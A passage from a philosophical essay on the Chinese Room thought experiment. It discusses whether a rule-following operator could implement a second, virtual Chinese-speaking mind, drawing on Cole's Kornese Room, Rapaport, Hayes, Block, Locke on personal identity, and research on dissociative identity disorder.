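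This answers Searle's inference, but the toothache room may well leave a reader with less faith in the computational theory of consciousness. On that theory, running the right program on the right input is enough for an experience, and nothing can have the experience without performing some nontrivial computation. Maudlin argues that these two claims are incompatible with a third, that a conscious state depends only on the physical activity going on at the time, so that placing an idle, unconnected object nearby could not affect it. He would give up the computational theory rather than the third claim. One can therefore think, as Maudlin does, that Searle failed to rule out a second subject and still not expect there to be one.

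Perlis took his version from Maudlin and added another level. In the electronic discussion by Hayes and colleagues, he says that Searle's brain produces Searle's mind, which produces a further mind when Searle carries out the memorised program. He likens this to the levels inside a computer. He says one mind is "making the other happen by doing the low-level legwork", so the two are not running side by side. For a computationalist, the operator's own mind already runs on neurons that know nothing of what he is thinking. Perlis proposes that the operator does for the second mind what his neurons do for his own.

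Harnad objected that we have no reason to think neurons do their work by manipulating symbols. Many other things happen in a brain, including protein synthesis, and some of them may be indispensable. If so, an operator who goes through the steps of a program is not doing what neurons do. A virtual Z80 is a real machine of its type because being one only requires responding to the commands in the right way. Computationalists and their opponents disagree about whether being a mind requires anything more, and the example of emulators can't settle that disagreement.

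In 2002 the philosopher John Haugeland used the same idea against the memorisation objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he complained that Searle asks what it would be like for Searle himself to consciously implement the operations that are supposed to be enough "to implement another mind". Haugeland says this confuses levels, and he regards Searle's failure to understand Chinese as irrelevant because Searle is only the implementer.

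This bears on Searle's method as well as his conclusion. To test computationalism by his own method, he would have to imagine that his brain ran a program for Chinese and that he was the resulting mind. In the thought experiment, he runs the program himself, and the resulting mind, if any, is somebody else. Memorising the rules does not help, because he would still be running the program rather than being any mind that results from it.

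### Why the operator would not notice

Perlis says we should expect that someone could keep a mind going entirely by his own conscious efforts and be unaware of it, because people do not "see" higher levels from lower ones.

Perlis illustrates this with chess. The clerk's sheet might contain very low-level rules for a chess program. They would mention only grids of dots, instructions for matching patterns of dots, and commands for a motor, not pieces, moves or opponents. If the rules were good enough, a person who followed them might play brilliantly without knowing that a game was going on. Perlis says chess would certainly be going on, although the person would not be playing it "in any interesting sense".

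He also imagines how the operator and the second subject, whom he calls Virtual Jah-Sur, would share a mouth. Following his instructions, the operator painstakingly moves his lips and tongue and makes what he takes to be odd noises. If computationalism is true, Jah-Sur knows that the noises are Mandarin words but is unaware of the effort behind them. The two also don't need to use the same brain region for language. The operator has his own Broca's area, which helps to produce speech, and by running the program he could give Jah-Sur a virtual one.

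Harnad denied that anyone in the chess example would be playing chess, since he believes that a chess program has nobody inside it to play. He also pointed out that levels are not needed to explain the person's ignorance. Someone given rules at the ordinary level of moves and pieces, but written in an unfamiliar code, won't know that he is playing chess either.

The second point is correct, and it fits Searle's original story better than Perlis's explanation does. The operator in the room handles whole Chinese characters, which are at no lower a level than the words of a conversation, and he is ignorant because he can't read them. This barely weakens Perlis's argument, which needs only the claim that someone can implement an activity without recognising it. A code can prevent recognition as well as a grid of dots can. But Perlis does overstate his case by defining higher levels as invisible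 from lower ones. A clever clerk might work out that box C always ends up holding four times the number in box A, and a patient operator might decipher some Chinese. The operator would then have learned a little of the language himself, as an archaeologist might, but that would be no reason to think he had gained access to Jah-Sur's thoughts.

### Is the operator running the program?

Searle and the defenders of a second subject both assume that a person who follows the rules is running the program. Hayes rejects this assumption, although he agrees with Perlis that Searle has misunderstood levels. He thinks the operator only *simulates* running the program, like a programmer who goes through faulty code with a pencil, muttering that "x becomes 17", to find out where it fails. A 2007 paper by Sprevak, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects to the related assumption that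 any system can run any program.

Hayes calls it a metaphor to say that a computer reads and obeys its instructions. When an instruction reaches the processor, it puts the circuits into a state from which the right changes follow by the laws of physics. For Hayes, an implementation is a mechanism that a program *causes* to behave in a certain way. The operator, by contrast, reads a rule, understands it and decides to follow it, and he could stop at any moment. Hayes compares him to a man who reads a novel, thinks deeply about life and becomes a monk. He doubts that the novel caused the man's decision in any ordinary sense.

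Hayes suggests a way to tell whether the program is really running or the operator is just a man following a set of rules. An experimenter asks the operator a question in Chinese and, while he is working on it, asks him in English how it's going or invites him to stop and come for a coffee. If he tells the experimenter to shut up because he is trying to keep track of the rules, he is just following them. If the program were really running, Hayes expects that whoever was speaking Chinese would ignore the English or ask in Chinese what those strange noises were.

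Hayes admits one way a person might come to run the program. The rules might sink in so thoroughly that they became, in effect, "compiled" into some internal code. But then a question in Chinese would put the man into a kind of trance, because the program would have to take over his jaw, hearing and attention. Hayes wonders what would happen if you asked this speaker, in Chinese, what it had in its left trouser pocket. It might deny all knowledge of trousers, or the man's hand might reach down to check without his knowing why. Harnad objects that the program in Searle's story could not be expected to answer this question, because it only takes in and gives out symbols and has no connection to anyone's pockets.

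The other three rejected Hayes's distinction, for different reasons. Block replied that deciding to obey a set of rules is one way of becoming a mechanism that is caused to "obey" them, and that the operator doesn't have to be in a coma for this to happen. In his view, an operator who snaps at you in English is implementing the program defectively, but is still implementing it.

Perlis pointed out that computer programs are interrupted too. An operating system can put a program aside and work on something else, and a user can suspend one halfway by typing ctrl-Z, yet nobody concludes that the program was not running before. Suppose the clerk falls asleep on his second trip down the sheet, just before line 4, when his boxes hold 3, 1 and 6. If he wakes an hour later and carries on from line 4, he still finishes with 12, and it would be strange to say that no multiplication had been under way.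 Perlis added that putting the operator in a coma would defeat the purpose, since he could not follow any rules and the virtual mind would collapse.

Harnad holds that a system implements a program as long as the rules take it through the correct series of states, whether or not any part of it is thinking. He imagines someone moving the bead of a one-bead abacus once, and asks what difference it would make if a motor moved it instead. A person may give up and a machine may break down, but both go through the same states while they are working. If Hayes wants the operator to be unaware of what he is doing, practice might achieve that without a trance, as it does when people drive while holding a conversation. Harnad suspects that Hayes wants to get rid of an awkward witness. He says Hayes would disqualify the man until he fell asleep, and then attribute to him whatever computationalists had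 wanted to attribute in the first place.

If the operator's English outburst is a fault, Hayes asked Block, when did the implementation become faulty? He suggested that the outburst might be a sensible way of protecting the Chinese work in the operator's memory, just as a busy computer might flash its screen when someone touches the keyboard. But this comparison counts against Hayes. As he said himself, the flash comes from a lower level of the system and is not part of the program the computer is working on, but that program is still running. By the same reasoning, the operator can complain in English, on his own account, while the Chinese program runs undisturbed.

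Hayes has a better reason for excluding the operator. Before computers, nobody had any idea how a physical mechanism could respond to the meaning of a symbol. Computationalism uses the computer to explain this, and the explanation works because the bottom level is only machinery. If a person at the bottom reads, understands and makes decisions, we have assumed the abilities we wanted to explain. Hayes gives the example of a word processor that corrects grammar but works only when "implemented" on Searle, which no customer would accept as software.

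This is a good reason not to use the Chinese Room as a model of how minds arise from matter, but a weaker reason to deny that the program is running in it. Hayes would accept a little man in the machine if a lower-level mechanism could explain him away, and computationalists believe that this is true of everybody. If the operator's mind runs on his neurons, the program ultimately runs on machinery too, with one more level in between than usual. Hayes answers that we cannot yet give such an account of people, and that it begs the question to treat them as implementations until we can. But that leaves the matter open, and he concedes that his notion of implementation is "not exact yet".

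If Hayes is nevertheless right, the operator isn't running the program, so his failure to understand Chinese has no bearing on machines that are. There is also no second subject in the room, because no running program is there to produce one. Computationalism survives, since Hayes can still expect an electronic computer running the same program to understand Chinese. In the trance, a program does run and perhaps a second subject does speak, but only by taking over the operator's body, as Hyde takes over from Jekyll. Anyone who wants to hold that one mind can run on the deliberate work of another therefore has to reject Hayes's account of implementation, and can draw on Harnad to do so, although Harnad doesn't believe there is a second mind.

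## David Cole's argument from a room that answers in two languages

The comparison with virtual machines makes it conceivable that the operator and the second subject are two different people, but it doesn't show that they are. David Cole tried to show it in *Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity*, which he presented to the American Philosophical Association in New Orleans in April 1990 and published the following year. He concedes more to Searle than most critics do. Rapaport, who commented on the paper at the meeting, quotes Cole as saying that Searle has "succeeded in proving that no computer will ever understand" a natural language. But Cole argues that the computer may still cause someone else to exist who understands the language.

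Cole concludes only that if running the program produces someone who understands Chinese, that person is not the operator. Searle could accept this and still believe that nobody in the room understands Chinese, but he would need a reason other than the operator's ignorance.

### The Kornese Room

Cole extends Searle's program to answer questions in Korean as well as Chinese, and calls the result the Kornese Room. The operator reads neither language. Rapaport sketches one way to arrange this. The operator always starts by checking which script is on the slip, then follows either the Chinese rules or the Korean ones. He keeps the facts from the two conversations in separate files, and no rule for one language sends him to the other's file. If one visitor says in Chinese that it is snowing and another asks in Korean about the weather, the Korean answer will not take the snow into account.

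The people outside seem to be corresponding with an elderly Chinese woman and a young Korean man. The two have different memories and opposed attitudes; she might revere Mao, for instance, while he loathes him. Each denies knowing the other's language. Cole asks us to suppose that the behavioural evidence for two individuals is "as clear as can be", even though only one man is at the desk, working in English.

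Rapaport sets out Cole's reasoning in six steps. If C is the Chinese speaker, K the Korean speaker and S the operator, they are:

1. C is not K.
2. C is S if and only if K is S.
3. So either C and K are both S, or neither of them is.
4. They cannot both be S, because then C would be K, which contradicts step 1.
5. So neither of them is S.
6. So C is not S.

The logic is sound, and Rapaport agrees. Cole builds the first two steps into his description of the room, and the rest follow from them.

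### Are there two speakers?

Opposed attitudes alone would not prove that C and K are two people, since most people hold some conflicting opinions. A diplomat may praise a treaty in Chinese and condemn it in Korean, but he will be embarrassed if someone confronts him with both statements in either language. K's statements could not embarrass C in this way, because she has no access to them and would reasonably answer that she has never met him.

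Better evidence that K and C are different subjects comes from what each one lacks. K understands Korean and C does not, and nobody can both understand Korean and fail to understand it. We don't have to take C's word that she doesn't understand it, since anyone who inspects the rules can see that nothing written in Korean ever reaches her file.

Philosophers who think that a person is simply a living human body will reject the first step, since there is only one such body in the room. They then have to say either that the man at the desk both reveres and loathes Mao, or that the answers express nobody's opinions. In the second case, the argument isn't about anyone, because "C" and "K" refer to no one, like the names of characters in a novel.

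The first step must therefore mean that *if* anyone understands the questions, different people understand the Chinese and the Korean ones. Rapaport makes the same point when he says the room would contain *at most* two minds, because Cole's argument doesn't address whether anything there understands Chinese or Korean. Rapaport believes that something does, but he argues for that elsewhere, on the ground that understanding can consist purely in handling symbols.

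### Is the operator equally related to both?

The second step relies on the symmetry between the two speakers. The operator knows neither language, follows both sets of rules in the same way, and shares neither speaker's memories, so any reason for saying that he is the Chinese woman is an equally good reason for saying that he is the Korean man.

The operator is a young man too, but that doesn't give him a better claim to be K, because his age and sex play no part in either conversation. If an old woman took over his desk, K would still describe himself as a young man.

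The symmetry depends, however, on how the programmers write the rules. They could interview the operator at length and write Korean rules that give the answers he would give if he knew Korean. K would then share the operator's opinions and seem to share his memories, while C would still differ from him in both. Cole can reply that he needs only one room in which the symmetry holds, but he would then need a further argument to draw any conclusion about rooms in which it doesn't.

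Symmetry fails completely if one of the two languages is English. In Searle's own story, the people outside also sent in questions in English, and the operator answered them as himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as an alternative to the Korean version. The answers would again suggest two individuals, Searle and another with a different history and different knowledge of the world. The argument is then much shorter. The English speaker is the operator, the Chinese speaker is not the English speaker, and so the Chinese speaker is not the operator.

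The shorter version has the advantage of applying to the room exactly as Searle described it. Korean becomes useful when Cole turns from the operator to an electronic computer. A computer has no opinions of its own to compare with the Chinese speaker's, so Cole compares the opinions of two speakers it produces.

### Taking the Korean rules away

Cole's conclusion must also hold for a room with only Chinese rules. It seems obvious that it would, because removing the Korean rules changes neither the Chinese rules nor what the operator does with them. If he wasn't the Chinese speaker before, he presumably isn't now. But philosophers have argued over a very similar step for decades.

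Bernard Williams, in *Problems of the Self*, imagines a man named Charles who wakes up claiming to remember the life of Guy Fawkes, the seventeenth-century conspirator. Everything historians can check turns out to be right, so we are tempted to say that Charles *is* Fawkes. The same thing could also happen to his brother Robert at the same time. They cannot both be Fawkes, since Fawkes would then be in two places at once and the brothers would be one man. Saying that one is Fawkes and the other merely resembles him would be, in Williams's words, an "utterly vacuous manoeuvre", because nothing could determine which was which. It is better to say that neither is Fawkes. Williams asks why we should say anything else about Charles if he alone had changed.

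Williams's argument has the same structure as Cole's, with Fawkes in place of the operator and the two brothers in place of the two speakers. Williams admits that his last step is "not a proof", because the number of candidates might affect what we ought to say.

According to Harold Noonan's *The Possibility of Reincarnation*, this step assumes that whether a later person is the same as an earlier one depends only on facts about those two, not on whether a third person exists. Several philosophers reject this assumption. On Robert Nozick's "closest continuer" theory, Charles is Fawkes if he continues Fawkes's mental life well enough and nobody else continues it equally well. Noonan shows that such a theory is consistent, but it has odd results. In the story with two brothers, one could truthfully tell Charles that he ought to be grateful to his brother Robert, because without Robert he would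 never have existed.

The same move would not help a defender of Searle who says that the operator is the Chinese speaker as long as no Korean speaker competes with her. In Nozick's theory, a candidate has to continue the other person's mental life, and the operator doesn't continue the Chinese speaker's. He remembers copying shapes all afternoon, while she remembers a conversation about her childhood. He is not a candidate even when there is no Korean speaker, so Cole's last step is safer than Williams's, though the two look alike.

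Noonan also describes a reply to Williams that would block the fourth step. David Lewis and John Perry hold that when one person seems to divide into two, both existed all along, sharing one body and one stream of thoughts until they separated. On this model, "the operator" might name two people, C and K. But C and K, unlike the people Lewis and Perry describe, never share a thought. The suggestion would not help Searle in any case, since it makes the operator two people who each understand an Asian language.

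### A change of operator

Cole has another argument for the same conclusion that works in a room with one language. Someone else could take over from the operator in the middle of a conversation. The new operator reads his predecessor's notes, finds his place in the rules and carries on. The Chinese speaker finishes her sentence and, if asked, remembers what she said an hour ago.

If she is one person throughout, she cannot have been the first operator before the change and the second operator after it, because the operators are two different people. We could say that she was only one of them, but both did the same job for her, so the sensible conclusion is that she was neither.

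If a colleague took over the clerk's multiplication sheet halfway down, he would finish the clerk's multiplication rather than begin a new one. Similarly, there is little reason, except the wish to avoid the conclusion, to say that one Chinese speaker ceased to exist at the change of shift and another began. The same reasoning applies when the programmers model the rules on the operator's own life. The speaker would closely resemble the operator, but she would still resemble him after a stranger had taken his seat.

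Neither of Cole's arguments requires the rules to be on paper. If the operator has memorised both sets, as in Searle's memorisation objection, the whole of the Kornese Room is inside him, but C and K are still distinct. They cannot both be identical with him, whether he works from memory or from a book. Replacing him takes longer, because he has to teach his successor every rule and tell him exactly how far he has got, but it is still possible in the same sense that memorising the rules was.

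### Neither the computer nor the program

Cole repeats the identity argument with a computer in place of the operator. If someone asks it in Chinese whether it understands Chinese, the answer will be yes, but if they ask in Korean, the answer will be no. Cole infers that "no single entity understands both Chinese and Korean", and that there are two subjects, which both depend on the computer. He rejects the systems reply because the system, too, would have to be both subjects.

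The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to a video game with two characters, one who is clever and fluent in Chinese and another who is stupid and speaks only English. The console that runs the game cannot be both clever and stupid, so these are not traits of the console. The comparison shows how traits can belong to something a machine produces rather than to the machine. It does not show that such a thing could understand, because nobody thinks the characters in today's games are really clever or stupid.

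Cole doesn't identify the virtual persons with the program either. A virtual person, he writes, "exists solely in virtue of the machine's computational activity", whereas a program exists even when it isn't running. If a single program handles both languages, it can't be identical with two different people any more than the computer can.

Rapaport thinks the concept of a process handles this better. A process is a program together with the current state of its execution, including the next instruction and the values of its variables. Two clerks working through copies of one sheet are executing one program in two processes, and one may have reached 8 while the other is still at 4. Since the Chinese and Korean parts of the program exchange no information, the Kornese Room's execution state splits cleanly into two. So even if there is only one program, two processes are running. Rapaport would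 identify the virtual persons with these processes, and he found signs in Cole's revised draft that Cole agreed.

The notion of a process also helps explain what happens when the operator changes. When the new man picks up the notes, the next instruction and the current values are unchanged, so the process continues with a different person executing it.

### Locke's day-man and night-man

Cole's arguments draw on Locke's theory of what makes someone one person rather than two. In *Of Identity and Diversity*, Locke (1694) defined a person as a thinking being that can, through consciousness, consider itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places. Someone is the same person as whoever did a past action if his consciousness reaches back to that action. Most readers have taken this to be a theory about memory. Locke distinguished the person from the soul and from what he called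 the man, a living human body. If a prince's soul entered a cobbler's body and brought the prince's memories with it, the result would be the same person as the prince, though everyone else would take him for the cobbler.

Two of Locke's cases closely match Cole's two arguments. In the first, "two distinct incommunicable consciousnesses" act through the same body, one always by day and the other always by night. Locke asks whether the day-man and the night-man would not be as distinct as Socrates and Plato. The Kornese Room would be a similar case if its two languages took turns. In the second, which Cole quotes, a consciousness passes from one thinking substance to another, and Locke concludes that "two thinking Substances may make but one Person". Cole's change of shift has the same structure, with two operators in place of the two substances.

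Cole goes further than Locke in one respect. Locke's day-man and night-man are never awake together, whereas the operator is awake and thinking in English the whole time that C is supposed to be thinking in Chinese. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* explains, Locke also held that two things of one kind can never occupy the same place at once. If the operator has memorised everything, there may be three persons in one head. Whether Locke could allow this depends on what he took persons to be. Some scholars think he regarded them as substances, things in their own right. Others think he regarded them as "modes", or attributes, and that his rule forbids only two *substances* of one kind from sharing a place. The second reading suits Cole, who concludes from the Kornese Room that persons are more abstract than the physical systems that realise them.

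On Locke's theory, the elderly Chinese woman is also younger than she seems. She may describe a village she grew up in, but her memories of it came from the programmers, and nobody lived them. Williams warns against confusing a claim to remember something with remembering it, because calling a memory real implies that it is correct. Her real memories, if she has any, begin when the operator first opened the rule book. They are still enough to distinguish her from K, because each can recall their own conversations but not the other's.

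Functionalists have their own reason not to assume that one body must contain only one mind. On their view, a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so a belief is a state that combines with other beliefs and with wishes to produce what someone says and does. C's belief that Mao was a great man combines with her wish to be polite, but never with any of K's mental states. Each set of roles is complete without the other, and nothing in the functionalist definition requires a separate body for each.

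Searle rejects functionalism, so none of this gives him a reason to believe in C and K. But he is trying to refute the theory, so its defenders can use it to work out what it predicts. It predicts that if the program is good enough for anyone to understand Chinese and Korean, the person who understands Chinese and the person who understands Korean will both be distinct from the operator.

### Can the operator understand without knowing it?

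Rapaport accepts that Cole's identity argument is valid but calls it unsound, or at least badly expressed. He thinks Cole is discussing the wrong relation. In his view, the operator *implements* C and K, and can implement both without C being K. He agrees with Cole that a second operator could take over, since it is in the nature of implementation that somebody else could do it, but he denies that this makes the Chinese speaker distinct from the operator.

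But it does, on Rapaport's own principle that implementation is not identity. He never says which of Cole's two premises is false, and his account gives no reason to doubt either.

His more serious disagreement is about whether the operator also understands Chinese. The identity argument cannot settle this, because two different people can both understand Chinese. So C could be someone other than the operator even if the operator also understood the questions.

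Rapaport tries to show how this is possible with a student who computes greatest common divisors without knowing what they are. He also describes a Korean scholar who writes brilliantly about some plays without realising that they are translations of Shakespeare. Rapaport says the scholar understands Shakespeare but doesn't understand that he does. This is true, but the scholar follows every line of the plays and is ignorant only of who wrote them, whereas the operator doesn't follow a single line.

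If the student learned in a mathematics class what a greatest common divisor is, she might eventually recognise her exercise as a way of finding one. Rapaport suggests that a computer running both halves of the Kornese program would make a similar discovery if the halves could share information, such as visual input, and would realise that it understood both languages. C and K would more likely merge into one bilingual speaker. The operator would notice only that the rules for Chinese had begun to send him to the Korean file.

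Another group of examples concerns doing things indirectly. If I put my hand in a puppet and make it write a numeral on a blackboard, I have written the numeral. Rapaport thinks this is still true if I work a marionette by its strings, and even if I press buttons that control a robot, though here he wonders whether it is more cautious to say that I *caused* the numeral to be written. Someone who presses the right buttons on a calculator finds a standard deviation, even if he has no idea what that is. On this view, the operator has two unrelated ways of understanding language, one for English and another for Chinese, just as someone can add in his head and on a calculator at once.

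The puppet examples show that people can *write* things indirectly, but not that they can mean things indirectly. Suppose a puppeteer who knows no Chinese follows a diagram and makes his puppet write "I am in pain" in Chinese. He has written the sentence, but he hasn't complained of anything. Rapaport raises this difficulty himself in *Views into the Chinese Room*, a later review of a collection of essays. A Chinese speaker could sincerely ask whether the person in the room is in pain. To give a sincere answer, someone has to know what "pain" means and consider how he feels. Rapaport asks who in the room does this, and who the "you" in the question refers to. If the operator has a headache and the answer that comes out is "No, I feel very well", he hasn't lied, because he hasn't answered the question.

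Rapaport then changes the calculator example in a way that brings him closer to Cole. He gives the operator English instructions for pressing the buttons on a calculator that understands Chinese. He says that the calculator and its program now understand Chinese, while the operator supplies the causal energy. He is willing to call this process a virtual person.

### Every level beneath

But in a letter to Cole three weeks before the meeting, Rapaport held to his view that every level does what the top one does, so the operator understands Chinese insofar as he is executing the program, though not when he stops.

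Rapaport has two arguments for this. In the first, someone writes a program in the language Lisp that finds greatest common divisors, and a computer translates it into the language C. Someone could then use the C version to find greatest common divisors without knowing that the Lisp version existed, so the lower level does what the higher level does. The second argument concerns a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can do the work of any other when given a description of it. Given a description of the divisor machine and the numbers 12 and 18, it produces 6. It might imitate the described machine step by step, or it might work out what that machine is for and use a method of its own. Rapaport says it computes greatest common divisors either way.

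This is right about greatest common divisors, because any procedure that reliably turns 12 and 18 into 6, and every other pair into the correct number, computes them. But the universal machine could do this without imitating the other machine, and then no virtual divisor machine would exist. Whether a virtual machine exists depends on the steps, and Rapaport considers only the results. If we judged by results, the operator would understand Chinese, but so would anything else that produced the right answers, and Searle was asking whether producing the right answers is enough for understanding.

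Rapaport also concedes that the levels are not, strictly speaking, executing the same process. By his definition, a process includes a particular program and set of variables, and both differ between levels. The operator's process of matching shapes is therefore not the process that Rapaport thinks understands Chinese.

Block had complained that executing the program wouldn't feel like understanding, since the operator would be aware only of working out which noises to make next. In his review, Rapaport replies that beginners in a foreign language feel much the same. They laboriously compute what the other person said and how to respond, and they may deny that they understand when a native speaker would say that they do. Rapaport would trust the native speaker. But beginners' efforts are a kind of understanding because they work out what a sentence means by turning it into their own language,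 whereas the operator could work for a lifetime without turning one Chinese sentence into English.

### Two opinions of Mao

Cole's answer relies on the two speakers' incompatible attitudes. Many people understand both Chinese and Korean, so crediting the operator with both creates no obvious problem. But if everything true of C's mind were also true of whoever implements her, the operator would revere Mao. By the same principle he would loathe Mao, because he also implements K, yet he may never have thought about Mao at all.

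Rapaport could limit his principle to understanding and leave attitudes out. His comparison of a process to an actor playing a part might help him here. Only some of what is true of a character is also true of the actor. The actor playing Hamlet kills nobody when Hamlet kills Polonius, but he does kiss the person playing Ophelia when Hamlet kisses her. But an actor doesn't mourn Hamlet's father or hate Claudius just because he plays the part well. The actor and the character share mostly what the actor physically does, not what the character thinks and feels. Understanding a question seems to belong with the thoughts and feelings, because C understands a question about Mao partly by connecting it with what she believes about him. The operator has none of those beliefs.

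He could also say that the operator reveres Mao insofar as he executes the Chinese rules, and loathes him insofar as he executes the Korean ones. This removes the contradiction, just as a house can be warm in the kitchen and cold in the attic. It is also close to what Rapaport wrote about understanding in his letter. But "the operator insofar as he executes the Chinese rules" then names what Cole would call a virtual person, one that reveres Mao, remembers a village in China, knows no Korean, and keeps all these traits when another operator takes over.

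Cole has the stronger argument about identity, and Rapaport's own account of implementation supports it. They still disagree about whether to say that the operator understands Chinese too. He does if understanding means carrying out a process that yields the right answers, but not if it means knowing what the questions are about. Throughout their discussion, both men assumed that someone or something understood the Chinese questions.

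## What would separate the operator from the second subject

While the operator works in a room, the Chinese speaker depends on some things outside the operator, such as the rule book and the notes. Once the operator has memorised everything, the two would share one brain, one pair of ears and one mouth, and whatever the Chinese speaker needs would be in the operator's memory.

### Marco and Polo

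In *The Right Stuff* (1987), the philosopher J. Christopher Maloney raised an objection using two characters, Marco, who has memorised the rules, and Polo, the supposed Chinese speaker in Marco's head. Marco learned the Chinese rules the same way he learned poker. We credit the poker to Marco, and nobody suggests that learning it created a separate poker player. Maloney's objection is that we have no more reason to credit the Chinese to Polo.

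If only Marco, the operator, could be the one who understands Chinese, Searle's argument succeeds, because Marco can't read a word of it. The objection also challenges the comparison with virtual machines. People learn recipes, dances and card games by following rules, and we don't usually posit a second, virtual subject in them when they do.

David Cole replies that the two differ in integration, or how much beliefs, memories and aims can influence one another. Marco's poker playing is well integrated with the rest of his mind. He plays because he wants to win money, and he bets less when his rent is due. If he catches an opponent cheating, he won't lend that man his car the next day. The Chinese rules have no such connections, so Marco may produce a Chinese sentence about his opponent's dishonesty and still lend him the car.

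Cole also describes a Poker Room, in which a man plays by manipulating ones and zeros without knowing that he is playing poker. Suppose he receives a row of digits that encodes a pair of queens and an opponent's bet. He follows his rules and sends back another row, which raises the bet. However hard he has studied the rules, he isn't hoping for a third queen, and he has no opinion about whether his opponent is bluffing. He might even be a cautious player when he plays poker with friends, while the bets he sends from the room are often reckless bluffs.

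This turns Maloney's comparison against him. A man can play poker by perfectly following rules he learned by study, and the play can still have nothing to do with his own hopes, fears and strategy. Marco's Chinese is much more like the Poker Room than like his Friday game.

But the Poker Room gives no reason to think that anyone else is hoping for a queen. Few people believe poker programs hope for anything. Cole's reply is therefore conditional, like his argument from the room with two languages. If somebody in Marco's head understands Chinese, the lack of integration is a reason to say that it isn't Marco.

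### Contact without integration

Marco and Polo would affect each other constantly, so integration must mean more than causal contact. If Marco has a headache, Polo's answers come slowly, and if Marco gives up, they stop. But Marco's headache cannot make Polo say "My head hurts." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Cole's point that Searle says too little about the conversation. The people outside might ask "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", and the answers would not be the operator's. His beliefs, memories and personality, apart from his industriousness, would be "causally inert" in producing them.

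Suppose Marco is playing poker while running the Chinese rules in his head. A spectator tells him in Chinese that the man opposite is bluffing. Polo, the second subject, thanks her and says he suspected it, but Marco folds. Marco remembers the spectator's words and could repeat the sounds, but their meaning has no effect on his decision.

Ordinary people also sometimes fail to connect their beliefs. A woman may know that her train leaves at noon and see that it is ten to twelve, but go on drinking her coffee. A reminder would get her moving, because both beliefs are available to her. A reminder would not help Marco unless someone translated what the spectator had said.

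If Marco learned Chinese, he would understand what Polo had been saying and could take a hint about a bluff, but understanding each other's words wouldn't make them one person. Marco might hear Polo praise Mao and disagree with every word. For the two to merge, Marco would have to reason from Polo's beliefs as he does from his own, without first hearing them and deciding whether to accept them. This difference between communication and integration matters again in the dispute about split brains.

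Isolation alone doesn't make a mind, either. The mechanism that keeps Marco upright works independently of what he thinks, and nobody considers it a person. A second subject's own states would also need to be integrated, so that what Polo says he had for breakfast affects what he wants for lunch. Yale's restaurant program had little of this integration, so Marco could memorise it without there being any reason to posit a second mind.

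Even Rapaport, who believes that the operator understands Chinese by executing the program, accepts integration as a practical way of counting minds. If the Chinese and Korean halves of a program cannot share information, he says, "for all practical purposes, there would be two minds". David Chalmers similarly relies on organisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he wrote in 1996 that the room could be seen as housing two minds, because the operator's experiences come from one organisation and the Chinese speaker's would come from quite another.

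### Working from nine to five

Block has a more mechanical answer to the thought that only the man is left in the system. In the passages that Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi reprints, he points out that someone who opens a computer sees many chips besides the processor, whereas someone who looks for the memorised system sees only a person. The other components are still there but harder to see. When the program called for moving the contents of one register (a small store for a single item) to another, the operator in the room copied from one piece of scratch paper to another. Once he has memorised the system, he copies between mental substitutes for those pieces of paper, so he does the processor's work and also stands in for the rest of the machine.

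Block concludes that the operator is an English system that implements a Chinese one, and that his body "houses two genuinely distinct intelligent systems". To show how the two differ, Block imagines that the operator runs the program as a job. He arrives on Monday morning and follows the rules until five, concentrating so hard on them that he doesn't try to work out what anyone is saying. If a visitor speaks to him in English, he follows the program and may reply with a request, in Chinese, to speak Chinese, or with a badly pronounced "No speak English", which he may not recognise as English. After five, he reacts to Chinese like anyone else who speaks only English.

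The operator glances at his watch now and then. Block compares these glances to the noise and heat a computer gives off, which come from the machine and are not part of what the program describes.

The employee would pass the test that Hayes proposed, in which an experimenter interrupts the operator in English to see who responds. He would pass because he is good at his job, without going into a trance. But an actor could also pass, by refusing to break character until five. The difference between them is, again, where information goes. If a line in the play revealed that someone was towing the actor's car, he would at least worry about it. If a visitor told the employee in Chinese that his car was being towed, Polo might offer his sympathy, but Marco would not find out until he left at five and saw that the car was gone.

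Pruss (2022), in *Chinese room thought experiments*, discusses a computer that runs several intelligent processes at once. If the computer contains several persons, then persons are software processes, and Pruss objects that they would temporarily cease to exist whenever someone put the processes to sleep. On this view, Block's timetable has Polo going out of existence at five and coming back at nine. A defender might answer that Polo is only dormant, since Marco still remembers exactly where he stopped, and Polo will finish on Tuesday the sentence he began on Monday. Pruss also notes that counting several persons is incompatible with animalism, the view that each of us is a living animal, because Marco is only one animal.

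Pruss also considers an alternative, that there is one person with two centres of thought. He finds this hopeless for computers, because it depends on what counts as one piece of hardware. It is unclear whether processes running on separate processor cores are running on one machine, and whether the answer changes if they keep switching cores, or if someone separates the cores and glues them together along an edge. A human body is a much clearer unit, so the view is easier to defend for Marco than for a computer. But this would not help Searle much, because Marco would then understand Chinese in one centre and not in the other, and his sincere report that he knows no Chinese would come from the centre that doesn't understand it.

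### Do memories pass between identities?

Block's comparison with multiple personality, now called dissociative identity disorder, relies on one personality being unaware of the others. Roepke, Priebe and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociative Identity Disorder and Partial Dissociative Identity Disorder*, describe the condition as the presence of two or more distinct personality states, typically with amnesia between them. Psychologists have tested whether this amnesia is complete. If it is, the patients would be examples of poorly integrated minds in one brain.

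Patients' reports of what they remember aren't enough to prove amnesia between identities, and neither are some indirect tests. In *Procedural memory in dissociative identity disorder*, Huntjens, Postma and colleagues gave 31 patients a task that measures how people speed up as they practise a sequence of responses. The patients seemed not to carry this learning from one identity to another, but 25 healthy people asked to simulate the disorder could produce the same pattern.

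A later experiment used a task designed to detect knowledge that people don't report. For *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder* (2012), Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally recruited eleven women with the disorder and analysed the results of nine. Each patient took part as two identities, one that remembered a traumatic past and one that reported no memory of it. Both identities answered questions about themselves, such as what their favourite food or hobby was. Two weeks later, the identity with amnesia learned three new words and then watched a long series of words on a screen. She had to press "yes" as fast as she could for the three new words and "no" for all the others.

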